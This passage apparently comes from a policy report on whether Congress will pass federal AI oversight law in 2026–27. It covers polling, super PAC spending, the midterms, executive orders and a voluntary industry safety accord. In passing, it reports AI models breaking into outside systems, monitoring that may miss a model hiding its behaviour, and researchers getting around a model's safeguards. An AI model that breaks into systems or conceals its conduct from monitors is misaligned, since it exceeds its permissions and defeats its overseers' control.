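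Each side's expectations matter just as much. If the developer thinks that lawsuits under the executive order will prevent any new state laws, it will pay no more than the $30 million that existing laws cost. Advocates who still see a 40 percent chance of new laws will insist on at least 32 points, so there will be no deal. The order was meant to help bring about a federal framework, but it could make companies less willing to pay for one. It would make a deal more likely if advocates also came to believe that courts would strike down state laws, because they would then settle for less.

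Some advocates also value the states' freedom to respond to unforeseen dangers. If they put that at 20 points, they need 52 points in return, which is more than the developer will concede. Groups that opposed the June draft despite its new federal duties hold a similar position. If the preemption clause expired after three years, the advocates would need less in return, because they would give up that freedom for a shorter time.

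The three comprehensive bills of November and December 2026 would set only a floor. In the example, a floor normally offers the developer nothing, because it adds federal costs and removes no state ones. The exception comes from a little-noticed clause in the state laws themselves. All three allow a developer to comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. (California's clause is narrower and covers incident reporting.)

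If the states designated a federal floor as equivalent to all their existing rules, the developer would no longer pay the $30 million for those rules, but it would still face $20 million in expected costs from new state laws. It would save money if the federal rule cost less than $30 million. The advocates would keep their chance of new state laws, worth 12 points, so they would gain from any federal rule worth more than 20 points. Both sides would benefit from a floor that cost between $20 million and $30 million. This range is smaller than the one a ceiling allows, and state officials could withhold the designation. However, no one would have to vote for preemption.

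The bills that members published are probably too strict to fit in that range. Resident inspectors, or a license for every release, would cost developers far more than the current state laws do. A developer might still support such a bill because it would slow its rivals too. The example leaves out this benefit, which Amodei's September essay suggests matters to at least one company. However, a company could want this benefit even if no state had regulated AI.

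Congress could next face pressure ahead of January 1, 2028, when Illinois's framework and audit requirements begin. If developers find in 2027 that qualified auditors are scarce, or that other states are writing incompatible audit rules, they will have a concrete reason to want a federal standard before then. The pressure would probably be weaker than in 2003 or 2016, because hiring another auditor is much easier for large AI developers than relabeling products nationwide was for food companies.

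## Does public opinion, or campaign money, move Congress on AI?

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI well before the incidents of 2026, but no federal oversight law followed. In a September 2024 YouGov poll, 72 percent wanted more regulation, up 15 points from a year earlier. Of the 40 industries YouGov asked about, AI was the one people most wanted to regulate, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

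One reason is that people can favor regulation without caring much about it, or care about it without basing their vote on it. Most AI polls measure preference, but legislators facing reelection mainly want to know how the issue will affect votes.

### What people say they want

The best recent poll is from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, two weeks after the extinction warnings. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and members of both parties mostly agreed (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing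 too fast*).

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and speed, as Gallup did in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll with a margin of error of 4 points, offered a starker choice between safety and innovation.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
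|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16, 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Safety matters more than innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| Gallup | April 25–May 5, 2025, 3,128 adults | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| YouGov | September 2024 | The AI industry needs more regulation | 72% | 83% of Harris supporters | 66% of Trump supporters |

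In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21 percent said too far. Majorities in both parties lean toward regulation on nearly every version of the question. But none of these pollsters asked about a specific bill, and someone who wants AI "under human control" may have no view on whether licensed verifiers or federal inspectors should test the models.

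### How the wording changes the answer

Small differences in a question can change the result by 15 points or more. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. In *Trump and AI*, which offered "not sure" as an answer, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent chose "not sure", including 42 percent of Republicans. Many of the president's own voters evidently had no firm opinion of his AI policy that a legislator would need to fear.

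Polling on which party people trust on AI is just as sensitive to how the question is asked. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans led Democrats by 42 percent to 40 in a New York Times/Siena poll in September, a gap within the margin of error. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39 percent did, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. So neither party had a clear lead on the issue two months before the election.

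Sponsors can also choose a question that suits them. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws, polled voters on the subject three times in 2025. One of its headlines reported a 9-to-1 margin for safeguards, and another reported a 3-to-1 margin against putting preemption in the defense bill. Both margins are large, but the smaller one came from the question closer to what Congress was deciding.

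On September 16, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Later that month, AP-NORC's figure was 64 percent of adults. The gap could reflect the different populations, the wording or news between the two polls.

### How much they care

AI seems far more important to people when pollsters ask about it than when people name their own concerns. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 percent of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That question combines two subjects, and someone who only worries about losing a job would say yes. Calling one more issue important also doesn't require respondents to rank it above any other.

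In an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote, while 22 percent named the economy, the top answer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that even these small numbers put AI above some long-standing political issues, and that in battleground states it ranked ahead of crime, gun policy and racism.

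Asking voters for their single most important issue is also too strict a test of whether AI matters to them, because a voter who chose a candidate over electricity prices may have had data centers in mind. Campaigns, which test their messages before paying to air them, behaved as if AI mattered. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. In almost half of the key House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its "redbox", a public web page where a party posts the messages it would like outside groups to use. One Montana advertisement showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction, but most of the committee's messages were about tax breaks for data centers.

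### Does opinion shape federal law?

Political scientists disagree about how far Congress follows the public, though less than headlines about their work suggest. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), by the sociologist Paul Burstein, reviewed 30 studies and found that opinion had a detectable effect on policy about three-quarters of the time that researchers tested for one. The effect was stronger on issues the public cared about. Burstein warned that scholars tend to study prominent issues, which would inflate the average. His later book, *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), instead used a random sample of proposals before Congress. It concluded that the public could get what it wanted, but mainly on the few issues that attracted its attention. Organized groups also did little on most of the other issues.

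Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of middle-income and high-income people and scored the positions of major interest groups.

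Support from middle-income people seemed to help a proposal when Gilens and Page considered it alone, but its effect fell almost to zero once they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and interest groups. A change happened about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people favored it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Opposition from interest groups mattered about as much. Even proposals that 80 percent of the public supported became policy only about 43 percent of the time, because American institutions make policy hard to change.

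Critics accept most of the data but dispute the claim that ordinary people have no influence. Middle-income and affluent majorities took the same side on about 90 percent of the questions. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, examines the 185 questions on which they differed and finds that the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. When two groups nearly always agree, a statistical model can attribute influence to one of them based on only a few cases.

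Both sides of the dispute over rich and poor accept that a large majority improves a proposal's chances without making a law likely, and that united opposition from organized groups reduces those chances. For AI, these points are probably more important than the dispute itself. Frontier developers were divided in 2026, so the opposition was weaker than in Gilens and Page's worst case, though the three comprehensive bills might reunite it.

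### Ninety percent support and no law

The attempt to expand background checks for gun buyers is the best-known American example of a large majority failing to get its way. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls over the following months, about nine in ten Americans supported checks on all gun buyers. Sens. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed a narrower requirement for sales at gun shows and online. On April 17, 2013, it won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

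Polls taken just after the vote showed that the 90 percent support was not firm. In a Gallup poll, 65 percent said the Senate should have passed the gun bill and 29 percent said it should not have. When Pew asked how people felt about the result, only 47 percent were angry or disappointed, and 39 percent were relieved or very happy. People had liked the policy in isolation, but once it became a fight between the parties, many of them trusted the bill's opponents more than its sponsors.

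Opponents also cared more. In a Pew survey that January, 23 percent of people who prioritized gun rights had given money to a group active on the issue, compared with 5 percent of those who prioritized gun control. A senator from a rural state could reasonably expect to lose more votes by supporting the amendment than by opposing it.

Congress did pass a gun law nine years later. After gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo and 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, a small bipartisan group negotiated a bill within weeks. Thom Tillis, one of the group's four leaders, later argued for turning industry standards on AI into law. The Senate passed the bill 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favor, and President Biden signed it on June 25. It added checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state crisis programs but left out the universal background checks that the public had wanted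 in 2013.

Public support for background checks had barely changed in those nine years. The sponsors had asked for less, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, supported them, and scandals and lawsuits had weakened the National Rifle Association. Only two of the 15 Republicans were up for reelection that year, and several were retiring. The majority's long-standing preference made the deal respectable, but other things had to change before Congress passed even a modest law.

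AI regulation has one advantage over gun control, in that few ordinary voters would be angry at losing an unregulated frontier model. The people who care most favor restriction. They include more than 800 local groups fighting data centers, according to a count Newsroom America attributes to Casey Newton. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of safety groups, described politics as "stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues compare such voters to single-issue voters on guns and abortion. Opposition to AI rules comes mainly from companies and investors, whose influence comes from money.

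### What the money bought

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation and federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

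Total donations were higher. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Some of that money could not go to campaigns. Anthropic, for example, gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

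Leading the Future copied a strategy that had apparently worked for the crypto industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million to defeat Sen. Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Brown lost, and the next Congress passed the GENIUS Act with Democratic votes. Such spending is meant to scare other members as much as to win the race. But in crypto's case, hardly any voters cared about stablecoins, and nobody was spending comparable sums on the other side.

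Both sides spent money on AI races. The largest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The primary therefore still went to a supporter of AI regulation, but other legislators may have learned from it that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in attacks.

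The networks then grew more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats, which wins goodwill but rarely changes who holds the seat. It even spent $200,000 supporting Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The big exception was South Carolina, where affiliated super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

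Newer safety groups also began spending in the autumn. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates supported by Leading the Future. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff protested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

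These results are poor evidence of what voters thought about AI, because the ads were often about something else. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. AI money paid for an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and one promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The outcomes also followed party more closely than AI policy. Most of the Republicans in close races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First had funded them, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

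Earlier research also gives little reason to think that donors can buy votes in Congress. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed roughly 40 studies and found that in about three of every four tests, contributions had either no significant effect on how members voted or the opposite of the expected effect. Those studies covered ordinary donations made before the Supreme Court opened the way for super PACs in 2010. They also measured recorded votes, so they would not capture a donor's success in persuading a committee chair never to schedule a markup, the stage at which most AI bills have failed.

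### Did voters give a mandate?

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and several people immediately called the result a win for AI regulation. Voters in 41 places considered local measures to restrict data centers, and 40 approved them. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, cites examples such as Edgewater, Florida, which wrote a ban into its city charter. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, writes that voters in exit polls called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress. She considers it "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won."

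In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who founded the advocacy group Evitable, reads the election as a vote to pause AI itself.

Candidate races give this view some support. Gina Hinojosa unseated Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate by beating Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers.

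But the Republican defeat had a simpler explanation than AI. In *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, Zimmermann (2026) describes the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Democrats also won where AI was a minor theme, and in a wave election the favored party will win with almost any message. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, even though he wants strong regulation and had reason to claim a mandate for it.

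Trahan's exit polls are inconclusive because voters can much more easily agree that something was a major factor than name it unprompted. A better test would compare similar districts where one Democrat campaigned on AI and the other did not. Even that would be difficult, because candidates campaign on AI where they expect it to help.

The local votes are the most direct evidence, and 40 out of 41 is hard to dismiss. But they took place where data centers were already controversial, and people near a planned site may object to its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. Their votes against a data center don't show whether they want AI models tested before release. Congress could respond to their concerns with a law on electricity prices, which House Republicans were already pursuing in September.

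### What a legislator might conclude

The disagreement matters because it changes how many votes a member could lose. In an imaginary district of 300,000 voters, suppose 80 percent favor an oversight bill and 20 percent oppose it.

| Assumption | Votes lost by opposing the bill | Votes lost by supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| As with guns in 2013: 1 in 200 supporters and 1 in 20 opponents vote on the issue | 1,200 | 3,000 |
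| AI decides few votes: 1 in 200 on each side | 1,200 | 300 |
| A mandate: 1 in 20 supporters and 1 in 200 opponents | 12,000 | 300 |

In the first row, the member should oppose the bill despite its 80 percent support. The second row is closer to the October polls, in which fewer than 1 in 200 voters named AI or data centers as their top issue. In that row, supporting the bill is safer by only 900 votes, or 0.3 percent of the total, which a member with a comfortable majority can ignore. An industry advertising campaign that turned 1 percent of voters against a member for supporting the bill would take away 3,000 votes and make opposing it the safer choice. In the third row, opposing the bill would endanger any member in a competitive district, and no plausible advertising budget would offset that risk.

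If the second row is right, voters would neither stop Congress from passing an oversight law nor force it to pass one, so party leaders, committee chairs and the president would remain mostly free to decide. Members would have little to fear from supporting a bill, provided they believed that the industry's money could not hurt them. The elections probably affected that belief most. Hashim expects members to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after South Carolina, but one defeat in a very bad year for Republicans is weak evidence that the money would fail in an ordinary year. Leading the Future also still had more than $20 million.

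Many Republicans in Congress hold safe seats and worry more about a primary challenger endorsed by Trump than about a Democrat. Their voters put safety ahead of innovation by 73 percent to 18, but could follow Trump if he campaigned against a bill, as many gun owners followed their party in 2013. A large share of Republican voters are unsure about his AI policy and could be persuaded either way.

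Members may also be looking ahead to 2028. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, helped found Leading the Future. The day after the midterms, he called AI "the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election" in *Special Edition* (Lehane 2026). Transformer's poll for its series on that election was headlined "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown", which again describes a preference. If many people lose their jobs to AI before then, more of them may vote on the issue. A legislator who expects that has a reason to support a bill in 2027, even if AI decided almost no races in 2026.

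## Do executive orders and voluntary agreements make a law more or less likely?

While Congress stalled in 2026, the Trump administration set up a system for examining frontier models before release, and six companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors. In the past, such arrangements have sometimes made a statute seem unnecessary and sometimes supplied the rules and experience on which Congress later built one.

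### From the June order to the December deadlines

The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a newsletter by binarybreakaway (2026), quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

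On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a milder version of a May draft. The planned review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Tech Policy Press points out that both the draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI". Even so, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a fundamental change from a hands-off approach.

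The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it.
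3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before the public does. Some reports, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, incorrectly describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process.

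Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but kept it secret. The Next Web reported that its tests and thresholds were classified. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at an August 4 White House meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Smaller developers were unhappy that they could not see the rules.

Although Trump had dismissed the September warnings about AI as a "hoax", on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which treats several of the dangers as real. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

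- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also make sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

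Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the document, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The executive order Trump signed the same day had little to do with safety. It directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law.

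The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created to coordinate AI policy. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December audit requirement by signing a contract.

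### What is binding, and on whom?

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Who can enforce it | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Early government access to covered models | Nobody directly | No stated penalty, though officials have other powers |
| September accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nobody directly | Political and reputational cost |
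| December deadlines | Auditors and safety teams by December 31, standards by January 31 | Nobody directly, though the task force can press for compliance | Political and reputational cost |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which has no legal meaning, but the accord may still have indirect legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and has long used that power against companies that broke public promises about privacy. Investors can sue over false statements, which is a risk for a company such as Anthropic that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither route lets a regulator order an audit or stop a release, and a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

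The accord does have one advantage over the bills, which is speed. The July FRONTIER Act would have given large developers a year to hire auditors, but the six companies promised to hire them within three months of signing. They could move this quickly partly because they had no detailed rules to comply with.

### Does a release now need government approval?

Section 3(c) of the June order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance preferred working with the companies over regulating them.

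Others say approval has become necessary in practice. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress called the framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Mondaq note predicts that taking part may be nearly mandatory, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. OpenAI's decision to wait for the administration's go-ahead on GPT-5.6 fits this description.

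The government also showed in June that it could take a model off the market. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it.

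It is unclear whether Commerce had the authority to do this. When a foreigner uses a model that runs on American servers, the software never leaves the country, so a court might decide that nothing had been exported. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23. Still, a developer that loses sales while a case is pending has a strong reason to cooperate, even if it expects to win.

A release does not legally depend on government approval, but a large American developer would take a serious commercial risk by releasing a covered model over the government's objections. The threshold is secret, so the number of models affected is uncertain. The consequences of refusing are also hard to judge, since the leading companies agreed to take part. "De facto licensing" describes the pressure well, but a licensing statute would also give developers published criteria and a deadline for an answer.

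### The case that self-regulation replaces a law

If companies appear to be dealing with a problem, legislators who are reluctant to regulate have a good reason to wait. Companies know this and may make just enough voluntary commitments to prevent a stricter law. The fight over recombinant DNA in the 1970s is the closest scientific precedent.

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound researchers with NIH funding, who could lose their grants for breaking them, but not private companies. Some local governments wanted more control, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at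 Harvard and MIT.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, mostly to extend the federal rules to everyone, and the Carter administration supported legislation. Sen. Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission and let local governments set stricter rules, while Rep. Paul Rogers wanted to limit local rules. Biologists lobbied hard against the stricter proposals. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977, and a House bill that cleared the Commerce Committee in 1978 never reached the floor. NIH then relaxed its guidelines, and private companies agreed to follow them voluntarily.

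The guidelines made it easier for Congress to do nothing, but they are only part of the explanation. By mid-1977 many biologists had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists presented the question as more settled than it was. Either way, legislators came to think the danger was smaller. In contrast, the AI companies' own disclosures in 2026 made the danger seem greater, and several involved models that had broken into outside systems.

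Video games are a purer example of self-regulation taking the place of a law. In December 1993, Sens. Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Two months later, Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission, but he also gave the industry a chance to write its own ratings. The companies formed a trade association, presented a rating system to Congress in July 1994 and opened a ratings board that September. The bill expired without a vote.

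Lieberman had used the bill as a threat, and the companies did what he asked. Shops took longer to enforce the ratings. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for ages 17 and over, 85 percent succeeded in 2000 and 13 percent in 2013. Outsiders could measure this cheaply and publish the results. They would find it much harder to tell whether an AI company's monitoring would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

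In July 2023 seven AI companies promised President Biden that they would have outside experts test their models before release. They intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. More than three years later Congress had still not passed a statute covering those issues, although the earlier disputes over preemption and testing explain much of the delay.

### The case that it prepares a law

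An executive order or voluntary agreement can also make a later law easier to write and pass. Officials learn how to examine frontier models, companies get used to being examined, and the arguments over definitions become less abstract. Companies that have already paid for precautions may then want a law requiring their competitors to do the same.

Foreign investment review began with an executive order, and Congress later put it into law in stages. In 1975 President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which monitored foreign purchases of American companies but could not block them. In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu had tried to buy the chipmaker Fairchild, Congress gave the president power to stop purchases that threatened national security, and President Reagan assigned the reviews to the committee. Congress wrote the committee itself into law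 in 2007, a year after an uproar over a Dubai company's plan to run operations at American ports. In 2018 Congress required the parties to some deals to notify the committee.

Until 2018, companies notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) voluntarily, but many did so because the president could later undo a purchase that the committee had not cleared. AI developers were in a similar position after June 2026. But Congress acted slowly on CFIUS. It added a blocking power 13 years after the committee was created and gave the committee a statutory basis after 32 years, each time following a controversy. The existing committee gave legislators a body to which they could assign new powers, but it did not prompt them to act.

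An industry's own rules can lead companies to want a law, as happened in the chemical industry. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, required its members to assess and improve the security of their plants. Those members ran only a small share of the plants at risk, and their competitors could avoid the expense. The council supported a federal law that would cover those competitors too. In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate high-risk plants and let it accept security programs that the industry had developed.

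Congress made that power temporary and kept extending it. The House passed another extension almost unanimously, but the power lapsed in July 2023 when Sen. Rand Paul, who later blocked the AI kill-switch bill, objected.

A voluntary program can also make a law more likely by failing. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that self-regulation was not protecting children's privacy online, and four months later Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Supporters of an AI bill could similarly point to a broken promise if a company had no auditor by the January 1 deadline, or if its auditor resigned over a lack of access.

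Some of the groundwork for an AI law already exists. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order, and its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). But California, New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all used the same threshold. The government's AI Safety Institute, which dates from the same period as the order, also survived and was renamed CAISI.

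### Which pattern does the accord resemble?

The accord looks more like the video-game ratings, in that companies under threat of regulation agreed to police themselves and the politician who accepted the offer presented it as a solution. Sacks wrote afterward that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called the accord only "a start", according to Basu. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but sets no date or condition for doing so.

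There is little direct evidence yet that the accord has weakened support for a bill. The Senate talks were at a standstill on the day it was signed, but the dispute over testing had begun at least two weeks earlier. Democrats published stronger bills in November and December despite the accord. It is more likely to have affected Republicans who were undecided in September and can now say that audits are on the way.

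The June framework is closer to the foreign investment committee, because it involves government staff and repeated reviews, backed by a real, if legally doubtful, power. Its secrecy limits how much Congress can learn from it. Legislators cannot easily copy a threshold that they are not allowed to discuss in public, and the smaller developers who might be subject to the next version of the rules cannot comment on it. Under the framework, the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, while the three comprehensive bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The longer the current system runs, the more its staff and procedures will strengthen the case for leaving testing with whoever does it now.

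The signatories probably still have little desire to bind their rivals. Internal teams and auditors cost little compared with training a frontier model, so the signatories have less reason to resent Microsoft, Amazon and smaller competitors than the chemical companies had to resent their own rivals. This would change if auditors began to delay releases.

The June shutdown has given companies a different reason to want a statute, as protection from the government. Days afterward, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quoted Anthropic as supporting a power to block unsafe models under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In July, Rasser called for a statutory review agency, arguing that the existing system let one company's unverified claims determine what happened to another's product. The July FRONTIER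 Act's ban on informal restrictions would have given developers some of that protection, which neither the accord nor the June framework can offer.

For the rest of Trump's term, the accord probably makes a law somewhat less likely because it gives reluctant legislators a reason to wait. But the audits and reviews make it easier to write one later. That could change quickly if the companies missed their deadlines or if officials shut down another popular model without explaining why.

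### What happens when the president changes?

The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, and could cancel the June order on the first day, much as Trump did with Biden's. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's December order against state AI laws, described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". A new president could not cancel the companies' own controls, but the companies could drop them once the White House stopped asking for them. Trump could also lose interest before his term ends.

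Safety advocates have a strong reason to want a statute, since opponents would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it. But while the state laws remain, advocates would lose less if the accord collapsed, because the safety rules of California, New York and Illinois would still apply. A federal law that preempted those rules would be riskier for them, because a president who disliked the law could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law.

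The effect on a developer depends on who it expects to win the presidency in 2028. A company that fears a stricter president has reason to seek a moderate law now, with limits on what officials may do. If it expects another president who prefers self-policing, it can keep the accord and avoid binding duties. Developers and advocates of oversight also both worry about getting a bad statute, because it would be hard to change. An advocate may choose to wait for a more sympathetic president rather than accept weak rules in 2027, and a company may prefer an unpredictable but friendly administration to a regulator whose next head it cannot foresee.

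## What does Democratic control of Congress change?

When the 120th Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will control both chambers for the last two years of President Trump's term. They will decide which AI bills come to a vote, but they will need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster and many more to override a veto.

### The seats and the arithmetic

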